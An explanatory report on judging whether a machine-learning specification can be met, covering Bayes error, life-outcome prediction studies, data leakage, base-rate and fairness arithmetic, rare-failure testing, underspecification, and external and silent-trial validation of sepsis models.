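The lowest error rate that any model could reach with the given inputs and labels is the Bayes error. Suppose the city's files describe only two kinds of family. The office later opens a case on 2% of the first kind and 30% of the second. A model cannot distinguish families with identical files, so its best guess for every family of the second kind is "no case", which is wrong 30% of the time. If a fifth of families are of the second kind, the Bayes error is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. In general, with *X* for the facts in the file and *Y*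 for the label:

Bayes error = E[1 − max<sub>*y*</sub> P(*Y* = *y* | *X*)]

In this example the best model never predicts a case, so its error rate equals the base rate. But the council could still use the files to tell families with a 30% risk from families with a 2% risk and decide whom to visit. When an outcome is rare, the inputs can therefore be useful even if the Bayes error is close to the base rate, but no model can meet a specification that requires an error rate below the Bayes error.

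### What more data can and cannot fix

Bayes error has three main sources, the first of which is missing inputs. If some families of the second kind have a grandmother who looks after the children, but their files don't mention her, the model has to treat them like the rest.

The second is noise in the labels. Suppose the best possible model predicts the outcome correctly for 96% of families, but clerks enter the wrong label for 5% of all families at random. The model will disagree with the records whenever exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens in 0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 95% = 8.6% of cases. No model could score above 91.4% on a held-out test, even though the best one is right 96% of the time.

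Finally, some of the events that decide the outcome happen after the prediction is made, so the model has no data on them. For example, a parent might lose a job three months later.

For numerical outcomes such as school grades, researchers usually measure squared error instead of counting mistakes. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split it into two parts. If *f*(*X*) is the model's prediction, the expected squared error is:

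E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

The first part, irreducible error, is the spread of outcomes among people with identical files, and it plays the same role as the Bayes error. The second, learning error, is the distance between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with that file. A better algorithm can reduce learning error but not irreducible error.

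The "more data" that teams often hope will fix a weak model can mean records of more people or more facts about each person, and these have different effects.

| Source of error | Records of more people | More facts about each person | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or coarse inputs | No effect | Helps, if the facts are relevant and available in time | Ask people directly |
| Noisy labels | No effect on the ceiling | Little effect | Recheck the labels, or average several measures |
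| Events still to come | No effect | No effect | Predict closer to the outcome |
| Learning error | Helps | Can make it worse | Use expert knowledge to narrow the choice of model |

Adding more facts about each person can increase learning error because the number of possible combinations of facts grows much faster than the number of people in the data. Lundberg and colleagues give the example of an expert who cuts a dataset to 1,000 inputs and lets the model combine them only in pairs, which still leaves 500,500 quantities to estimate.

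### Estimating the ceiling before training

Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues built a tool called Snoopy because they kept meeting users who expected more accuracy than their noisy data allowed (*Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, 2020). The user supplies a representative dataset and a target accuracy. Snoopy estimates the Bayes error without training the final model and reports whether the target is realistic.

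The estimate relies on a simple classifier called nearest neighbour, which finds the most similar case in the training data and copies its label. Suppose there are so many records that the nearest neighbour has practically the same file as the new case, and that 10% of people with any given file have the outcome. The copied label is wrong if exactly one of the two people has the outcome, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. The best possible model predicts "no" every time and is wrong for 10% of people.

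Cover and Hart showed that one can also reason in the other direction, from the nearest-neighbour error to the Bayes error. If *R* is the nearest-neighbour error with unlimited data and there are two classes, then:

*R* ≥ Bayes error ≥ *R* / (1 + √(1 − 2*R*))

With *R* at 18%, the square root is 0.8 and the lower bound is 0.18 / 1.8 = 10%. No model can be more than 90% accurate, so a specification that requires 95% is unrealistic. But the bound doesn't guarantee that 90% is achievable. If the outcome is a coin toss for 36% of people and certain for everyone else, the nearest-neighbour error and the Bayes error are both 18%. Because Snoopy compares the target with the lower bound, it would classify a target of 88% as realistic even in this case, where no model can be more than 82% accurate.

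Unlimited data is a strong assumption, because in a real dataset the nearest neighbour may differ a good deal from the new case. This tends to raise the nearest-neighbour error, and the result then overstates the Bayes error. The number of records needed to avoid this grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Snoopy reduces the problem by using pre-trained models to convert each image or text into a shorter list of numbers. A conversion can lose information, so Snoopy tries many and keeps the lowest estimate.

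A verdict of "unrealistic" may therefore mean only that there are too few records. To check, the auditor can plot the nearest-neighbour error as the sample grows. In the example, 95% accuracy becomes possible only if that error falls from 18% to 9.5%, which is unlikely if the curve is already flat. Snoopy also fits a formula to the curve to estimate how many more records would be enough. Renggli and colleagues trust this estimate only a short way beyond the existing data, because the formula's predicted error always falls to zero eventually, which makes any target look reachable.

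The researchers tested Snoopy on six standard image and text datasets after corrupting 20% or 40% of the labels, and on image datasets containing human annotators' labelling mistakes. The best published models make few errors on most of the clean versions, so the researchers could roughly calculate the Bayes error after corruption. Snoopy's estimates were close to that figure. They were usually at least as good as those from logistic regression or an automated search for the best model, although logistic regression did slightly better on two text datasets. On a dataset with 100 kinds of image, Snoopy took about 16 minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning a large model with one combination of settings took almost ten hours.

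None of the tests used tables of facts about people, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the city's files. The Bayes error also depends on the labels. If case openings are a poor measure of need, a Bayes error of 2% shows only that case openings are predictable. An accuracy target is not very informative when the outcome is rare. With a base rate of 5%, a model that predicts "no case" for every family is 95% accurate.

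### The Fragile Families Challenge

Another way to look for the limit on predictive accuracy is to have many teams attempt the same prediction. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues did this in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), using data from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9, and had tested children and observed their homes. The teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families.

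The study had collected information when the children were 15 but not yet released it, so the organisers could give the teams the outcomes for half of the families and keep the rest to score the predictions. The six outcomes were the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and whether it was evicted, and whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training. The organisers received valid predictions from 160 teams in 2017 and scored them with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as predicting the average for every family.

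The best *R*² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An *R*² of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11% smaller than from guessing the average for everyone. A simple benchmark with four variables did almost as well as the best submissions and better than many others. It used the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, plus the same outcome or a similar one measured at age 9.

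The teams used a wide range of methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them brought little improvement. This makes it unlikely that a more sophisticated algorithm of the same general kind would have done much better with these data. The task was also easier than a real forecast in one respect, because the teams trained on outcomes from the same age-15 survey that the organisers used for scoring, while an agency has to train on past years and predict future ones.

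A model with an *R*² of 0.05 can still be useful. Suppose 5% of families will be evicted, and a model picks out a tenth of all families with a 20% risk, six times the risk of the rest. Its *R*² is about 0.05, and a charity that offers free legal advice might find it useful. But the council in the earlier example wants nine out of ten flagged families to be real cases. To meet that requirement and find even half of the cases, with the same 5% base rate, a model would need an *R*² of at least 0.43, far higher than for any of the six outcomes.

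### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They mostly chose children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted, along with some whose grades it had predicted roughly correctly. The lead interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

Some outcomes depended on events that happened after the last survey the models could use. Bella's father died after that survey, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the term when the study recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and played video games. He reported a grade average of 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with a prediction of 3.15. His grades recovered once his mother stopped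 this. The recorded average was also a noisy label, because one bad term was a poor measure of how he generally did at school.

Other relevant facts were already present by age 9, but the survey missed them or recorded them too coarsely. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Hennessey said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview, she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes put her out of the house.

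The interviewers did not find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because the missing fact was different for each child. But the interviews cannot show how much each source of error contributed. People can nearly always find a reason for a bad year in hindsight, such as a parent's death, even though many children who lose a parent keep up their grades. The training set also contained only 2,121 children, so learning error may have been large, and a much bigger dataset might have produced better predictions.

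### Richer data and larger models

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) argued in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* that accurate predictions about individuals are possible with sufficiently detailed data. They used Danish government registers that cover about six million people and record jobs, income, addresses and diagnoses by the day. Their model, life2vec, uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. It treats each event as a short sentence and a life as a sequence of these sentences. From records for 2008 to 2015, it predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would survive the next four years.

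Life2vec scored 0.41 on a corrected version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. This was 11% better than the baselines, which included life tables, logistic regression and other neural networks. Because the score is a correlation, its square, about 0.17, is roughly comparable to *R*². That is close to the best results in the Fragile Families Challenge. The comparison is approximate because the outcomes differ and both measures depend on how common the outcome is among the people tested.

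The result shows that a transformer can extract more from detailed registers than older methods can. It is weaker evidence against the Challenge's findings, since diagnoses obviously help predict death and a teenager's grades may have no equivalent predictor. Savcisens and colleagues also had the model predict answers to four personality questions. The model scored higher than a recurrent neural network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The researchers attribute much of the model's versatility to the dataset.

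A later competition gave transformers and simpler methods the same task. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. Some teams worked with a survey that had known outcomes for 1,382 people, and some also used government registers with about four million people in the training set. The score was F1, which combines PPV with the true positive rate:

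F1 = 2 × PPV × TPR / (PPV + TPR)

The winning model on the register data, a conventional ensemble of decision trees, scored 0.59. It identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it flagged had one. A fine-tuned language model and a model based on life2vec each scored 0.57. The best model on the survey data scored 0.76, but part of its lead came from the survey's higher base rate. When the researchers matched the base rates, its score dropped to 0.63.

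Training the register model on more than about 100,000 people improved it very little, so a shortage of cases was not the main source of error. The survey model did at least as well with fewer than 1,000 training cases because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children, which the registers did not record. Without those answers, the survey model's performance fell substantially. Asking people directly may not work for an agency, because they may answer less frankly when a benefit or an investigation depends on what they say.

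Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was due to chance. They simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions were fully known, and left to chance only how quickly a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy succeeds and whether contraception fails. A model that had all the relevant facts would score only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey population and 0.88 to 0.96 on the register population, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best models scored well below these ranges. But the simulation left out chance in jobs, health and relationships, so the highest achievable score is probably lower.

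The registers in the competition excluded medical treatment and prescriptions, so the result doesn't contradict life2vec's success in predicting mortality. The competition also took place in 2024, and both language models and models for tabular data have improved since then. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found that four general language models estimated people's life satisfaction in 64 countries less accurately than ordinary linear regression did, but those models date from 2024 and early 2025. We don't yet know whether the newest models would do better. An auditor can reasonably ask a supplier who claims they do to show it on the agency's own records.

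### Compare with a model of a few variables

The easiest way to get evidence on whether an outcome can be predicted well enough is to fit a regression with two to four obvious inputs and see how much more accurate the complex model is. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a model using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

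Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026). They used the Fragile Families data to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03. The benchmark for each outcome was a regression on the single input most strongly associated with it, and the median gain over this benchmark was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median gain was 0.06. They did not test newer foundation models for tabular data, and they used only half of the sample (2,121 families).

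*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites other studies in which a single variable, or information about the neighbourhood or school district alone, predicted outcomes about as well as more complex methods. If the city's model barely improves on a rule based on rent arrears and past contact with the office, the council could use the rule, which caseworkers can understand and challenge. Similar accuracy does not prove that better prediction is impossible, because the model and the rule may both lack the same important input.

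An auditor who compares a model with a simpler one should tune the threshold for both, or compare them on AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. Sivak and colleagues report that the best register model had an F1 of 0.59, against 0.19 for a regression on basic demographic facts. But the regression flagged only people whose predicted chance of having a child was above 50%, while several teams chose their thresholds to maximise F1. Since 15% of people had a child, flagging everyone would have scored 0.26, which is higher than the regression's score. With a lower threshold, the regression would probably have scored much better.

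### Compare with a model that only knows the past

A model can also score well by repeating what was already true of a person. To detect this, the auditor trains a second model only on background facts that predate the period of interest, such as family circumstances at birth or an earlier value of the outcome, and compares its score with the first model's. Hardt and Kim (2022) call this comparison a backward baseline in *Is Your Model Predicting the Past?*

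Cantrell and colleagues' full procedure predicted a teenager's height with an *R*² of 0.62, making height one of the most predictable outcomes they found. A model with only two inputs, the child's sex and height relative to others at age 9, also reached 0.62, because tall children had mostly become tall teenagers. The full procedure had at first seemed to learn something substantial because the researchers compared it with a model that used sex alone, which reached 0.33.

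Suppose the city's model has an AUC of 0.80, and a model that uses only whether the office opened a case on the family in earlier years has an AUC of 0.78. The city's model then mostly lists families the office already knows. The council doesn't need machine learning to produce that list, and the model may do little to help find families whose trouble is new. The auditor can check this by calculating the city model's AUC for only the families with no earlier case. If it is close to 0.5, the specification should not include a promise of early warning.

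A strong backward baseline is acceptable if the council only wants to keep in touch with families who have needed help before, because those families' history is then the right thing to use.

### Search for inputs that would not exist yet

An unusually good result may come from leakage, in which information that would not be available at the time of the decision gets into the training or test data. Leakage makes an infeasible specification look feasible, and the performance disappears when the agency starts using the model. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reports of leakage from 17 fields. In one case, researchers predicted high blood pressure with inputs that included the drugs used to treat it.

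Leakage can be hard to spot, even for careful organisers. Sivak and colleagues identified a possible source in how Statistics Netherlands works out which unmarried people live together as couples. If a statistics office infers this partly from a child that two people later have, a column about partners in 2020 contains information about births in 2021. The column's date would look correct, so only someone who asked how the office filled it in would find the problem.

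For the city, the auditor should list every input with the date staff enter it and any later date they might change it. A field for the family's caseworker may be blank until a case opens, and if so, it leaks the outcome to the model. The safest test uses a copy of the database saved on a past date, since a current copy may contain later corrections. The auditor can also remove the most influential inputs one at a time and ask staff about any whose removal sharply reduces performance. Training on earlier years and testing on a later one will reveal some leaks and show whether past patterns still hold, but it will miss the leak from the caseworker field because that leak is present in every year.

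Records of related people can also leak information between the training and test data. Sivak and colleagues kept each household entirely in one or the other, because two partners usually have the same child. This precaution is especially important for a feasibility study based on nearest neighbours. If the city's database has separate records for two parents at the same address, each may be the other's nearest neighbour. Copying one parent's label to the other would almost always be right, so the estimated Bayes error would be close to zero no matter how unpredictable the outcomes were for new families.

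## Whether the requirement can be met and shown before use

A specification can be unrealistic even when the outcome is fairly predictable. An auditor can often use arithmetic with the base rate to show that the required numbers are unattainable, without estimating the Bayes error. Other requirements contradict each other or would take decades of testing to confirm.

### Working backwards from the base rate

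Suppose a hospital wants to screen for a condition that 1% of its patients have, and the specification requires 90% sensitivity (the true positive rate) and 90% specificity (the share of negative cases that the model does not flag). Of 10,000 patients, 100 have the condition. A model that exactly meets the specification flags 90 of them, but it also flags 990 of the 9,900 patients without the condition. Only 90 of its 1,080 flags are correct, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is about 8%.

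If the hospital wants half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the model can wrongly flag no more than 90 of the 9,900, a false positive rate of about 0.9%. Rearranging the PPV formula gives the highest false positive rate that a requirement allows:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The auditor can compare this figure with what similar models achieve. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of 31,951 hospital stays. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a false positive rate of 12.4%, which gave a PPV of 14.5%. To reach a PPV of 50% at the same sensitivity, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 2.1%, a sixth of what it was. A supplier who promises such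 a low rate should be able to explain what its model has that the existing one lacks.

Staffing limits can also make a requirement impossible to meet. The share of cases a model flags is *p* × TPR / PPV, where *p* is the share of cases that are positive, TPR is the share of positive cases the model flags, and PPV is the share of flags that are correct. For a given *p* and TPR, the model flags the fewest cases when every flag is correct. If 5% of cases are positive and an agency wants to find 80% of them, it has to act on at least 4% of all cases. An agency with staff to handle only 2% of cases can't meet that requirement even with a perfect model.

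The base rate has to come from the population in which the model will be used. Developers sometimes test on equal numbers of positive and negative cases because positives are scarce. A model with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a positive predictive value of 90% on such a test set, but only 8% in a hospital where about 1% of cases are positive.

### Fairness requirements that contradict each other

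Many specifications also require a model to work equally well for different groups. The formula above limits what "equally well" can mean. Suppose that 50% of one group and 30% of another have the outcome, and that the specification demands a PPV of 70% and a miss rate of 30% in both. Take 1,000 people from each group:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
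| Correctly flagged (70% of them) | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged (for a PPV of 70%) | 150 | 90 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

People without the outcome are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged if they belong to the first group. The team could instead fix the false positive rate at 20% for both groups and keep the miss rate at 30%, but the PPV would then be 78% in the first group and 60% in the second.

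*Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this relationship to explain the dispute over COMPAS's more frequent false alarms for Black defendants. The tool's developer replied to critics that a high score meant roughly the same chance of re-arrest for Black and white defendants. Both sides could be right because the recorded re-arrest rates differed between the two groups.

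The pattern also appears in Tuttle and colleagues' hospital data. The sepsis model performed similarly for white and Black patients on PPV (14.3% and 16.3%) and sensitivity (63% and 60%). But sepsis was about twice as common among the white patients (3.9% against 1.9%), and the model wrongly flagged 15.3% of white patients without sepsis, compared with 6.0% of Black patients without it.

When base rates differ, no useful model that makes any false alarms can have the same PPV, miss rate and false positive rate in both groups. An auditor who finds that a specification requires all three to be equal can send it back before anyone trains a model. The result doesn't rule out equality on two of the three, or a model that makes fewer errors in both groups. It also allows small differences when the base rates are close. With base rates of 5% and 4%, and a PPV of 50% and a miss rate of 30% in both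 groups, the false positive rates are 3.7% and 2.9%, a difference many agencies would accept.

Which measure should be equal across groups depends on what a flag leads to, so it can't be determined from the arithmetic alone. If a flag leads to an intrusive investigation, people without the outcome have a strong claim to equal false positive rates, but the miss rate may matter more if it leads to an offer of help. Base rates are also calculated from the recorded target, so a difference in arrest rates may partly reflect policing.

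### Failures too rare to test for

A consistent requirement may still be impossible to demonstrate. Suppose a hospital wants a model to decide which emergency patients can go home, and requires that no more than one in 100,000 of the patients sent home die for lack of care. If the true rate of such deaths is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so *n* cases without a death show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. The hospital therefore needs about 300,000 such cases. If it sends 30,000 patients home each year, the test takes ten years.

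A single death would raise the number of cases needed to about 474,000. The test is also hard to pass. A model that only just met the requirement would have a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 cases without a death, and one ten times safer would have a 74% chance. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the hospital learns of every death, although some patients will die elsewhere.

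Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing, if nothing else is known about it. Aviation authorities ask for some flight-control functions to fail less than once in a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years.

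Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied similar reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans' driving resulted in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

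Developers can test a system in simulation, where they can run rare situations as often as they like. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for arguing that autonomous systems are safe, accept simulation as one source of evidence and consider millions of miles of road tests impracticable. But they warn that it may be difficult to convert a machine-learning component's results on trial data into a probability of failure. Simulated miles are evidence only to the extent that the system fails in simulation where it would fail on the road. That is hard to establish for cars and probably harder for systems that inform decisions about families or patients, whose behaviour no simulator reproduces well.

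Evidence from before the test can also reduce the number of test cases needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao et al., 2020) applies this approach to driverless cars. Suppose engineers are 90% confident, from the design and earlier versions, that the hospital's model fails no more than once in a million cases. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is assigned to a failure rate just above one in 100,000, which is the hardest for testing to detect. The engineers would then need about 83,000 cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the model meets the requirement. If they start with only 50% confidence, they need about 327,000, so the saving disappears. An auditor should therefore ask what the 90% is based on, particularly if nobody can inspect the model's inner workings.

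Staged release first uses the system where mistakes do little harm or where people check every output, and expands its use as evidence accumulates. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles and found that the driverless cars had fewer injury crashes. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so the comparison provides much less evidence about deaths. Staged release also changes the requirement, because the public takes part in the test. A specification that relies on staged release should state what must be true before each expansion and what result would end the project.

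### Feasibility reviews and a decision gate

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power already have to write a safety case, a document arguing that a system is acceptably safe. Bloomfield and colleagues, in safety case templates written for Britain's defence laboratory, list feasibility among the properties of a well-defined requirement. They recommend analysing feasibility at the start of a project, as part of the requirements review. If the requirements fail that review, the team may be able to settle for part of the original function.

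For a machine-learning component, the reviewers ask whether training can reasonably reach a solution with the data and constraints provided. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder to judge than for conventional software. Their method also has reviewers list and answer "defeaters", which are specific reasons a claim might be false. For the emergency-department model, a defeater might be that the hospital never hears about patients who die at home.

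Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, propose an even earlier check. They reviewed the software requirements of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, and added a "decision gate" at which developers must assess whether a function needs machine learning. If ordinary programming can do the job acceptably, developers must use it instead.

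One test is whether someone can write down the requirement completely. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" fails because no list of conditions covers everyone who counts as a pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs. "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" passes because radar and signal processing can do it. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so the second requirement is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting people, but not for one that has to choose which of two obstacles to hit.

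A public agency could use the same gate. If the law grants a benefit to everyone below a certain income, a programmed rule applies the law exactly, and a model trained on past awards would only add errors. The gate is less useful for a construct such as need, which nobody can define completely, because it allows machine learning in exactly the cases where testers have the least to check it against. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that without a specification, about half of the standard's recommended verification and testing methods no longer apply.

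One proposal is for developers to write the strongest partial specification they can. For a model that detects pedestrians in images, it might state a condition that every pedestrian meets, or a change that should not affect the model's output, such as moving a pedestrian to another part of the image. These statements cover inputs that are not in any dataset, and a held-out test usually doesn't check them.

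### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Suppose nearly every family with rent arrears in the city's records also has a disconnected phone. One model relies on the arrears and another on the phone, and both have the same AUC on held-out records. If a charity starts paying phone bills, the second model stops finding families in trouble while the first still works. The specification required only a certain AUC, so it gave the developers no reason to prefer the first.

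D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed (the number that sets a model's starting values), may determine which of these models the developers get. The researchers varied such choices in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. In every application, they found models that did equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on tests designed to resemble real use.

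Underspecification is a different cause of failure from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. In one example of such a conflict, doctors had drawn surgical ink around suspicious lesions in a skin-cancer dataset, and a model learned to rely on the ink. The best possible model for a held-out test from that dataset would also use the ink, so retraining would probably produce the same fault. With underspecification, a sound model may score as well as a flawed one, but nothing in the process selects the sound one.

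D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that can reveal the difference:

- A stratified test compares performance across parts of the data. The city could calculate the AUC separately for each district or type of household.
- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as records from a later year or from an office with different software.
- A contrastive test changes one thing in a case and checks the effect on the output. Changing the format of an address shouldn't alter a family's score.

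The auditor can have the team train ten copies of the planned model that differ only in their random seed, and run the stress tests on each. If all ten fail in the same way, the data or the target probably conflict with the intended use. If some pass and others fail, the specification is missing a requirement, and the team should add it. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that such requirements can be enforced without reducing held-out performance.

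Experts can supply requirements that are missing from the data. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) checked a prostate-cancer risk model for violations of clinicians' expectations, such as the predicted risk falling when an increase in one measurement should raise it. However, a stress test covers only behaviour that somebody thought to require, and experts' expectations can be wrong.

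Underspecification also affects individuals. Two models that each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong may disagree on no cases, or on 200 if they never get the same case wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found such conflicts in medical models, where the same patient's predicted risk could lead to monitoring or intensive care depending on the model. Combining several models and having the system abstain when they disagreed reduced the conflicts. Staff then have to handle the cases where the system abstains, so the specification has to allow time for this.

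Disagreement between equally good models matters more in some projects than in others. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that even when many such models exist, their predictions can largely overlap, so disagreement may be far less severe than the worst case. Measuring it takes little extra work once a team has trained several copies of its model. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that European law requires providers of high-risk systems to report on performance for specific individuals, and proposes measuring disagreement as a way to comply. But agreement doesn't show that a prediction is right, since all the copies learned from the same labels.

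### The Epic Sepsis Model

A hospital that buys a model faces a further difficulty, because the supplier has usually tested it elsewhere. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

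Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). At the alert threshold they examined, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Choosing 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model was less than twice as good as chance. Since 7% of stays involved sepsis, only about one in eight patients with an alert had it.

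Much of the gap seems to come from how the target was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order tells the doctor little.

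Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It would, but the model would also miss more than 67% of cases, and changing the threshold would not change its AUC.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital can adjust to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it had a chance to predict.

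| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | PPV | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The second version is clearly better than the first, which had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14% on the same patients. But a hospital still can't rely on another hospital's results, as the table also shows. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower PPV than Oregon, largely because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. A hospital that used Emory's threshold of 37 when it needed one of 14, like Michigan's, would miss many more cases than it expected.

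The last column counts patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a completed blood count. Epic advises against relying on the score for these patients, so the researchers excluded them. If a hospital's requirement is to catch 60% of all sepsis cases, Michigan's result amounts to about 42%, unless staff find the excluded patients some other way.

Epic said that 95 health-care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

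### What a silent trial can show

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on live cases but hides its output from the staff who make decisions. A fairly short trial would have shown that the first Epic model missed most sepsis cases. With sepsis in 7% of stays, 1,000 stays contain about 70 cases. If the model caught 23 of them, the hospital could estimate the model's sensitivity at roughly 22% to 44% and conclude that it did not meet a 60% requirement. The hospital would also have seen how many alerts the model produced and how many came after a doctor had started treatment.

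Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version while it ran silently in three Massachusetts hospitals for eleven weeks. Their results depended heavily on what the specification counts as a success. When evaluated once per hospital stay, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one. This evaluation uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else, so it relies on knowing who will develop sepsis and when, which nobody knows at the time.

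The researchers then checked, at every hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of the latest scores. The average AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53.

The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over a twelve-hour horizon. Their hospitals had adjusted the model locally, unlike Tuttle's. Tuttle's figure also averages separate results for each hour after admission, so it does not rise when the model gives higher scores in the early hours, when most sepsis occurs. Nurses answer alerts one at a time, so an alert requirement should refer to individual alerts and state the time horizon.

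A silent trial can also reveal faults unrelated to medicine. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a model that reads kidney ultrasounds to predict which infants will need surgery for a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out images but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it classified every kidney as blocked. The new patients were younger and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for these differences barely helped. The drop was mainly due to file format, as the training images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85.

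Because the team had used the first silent trial to repair the model, it ran a second on new patients, in which the AUC was 0.91 to 0.92. The team had aimed for 90% sensitivity, and the model reached at least 97%. But the second trial included only 28 patients with a blockage, many of them scanned more than once. Even if the model had missed none of the 28, its true miss rate could still be about one in ten.

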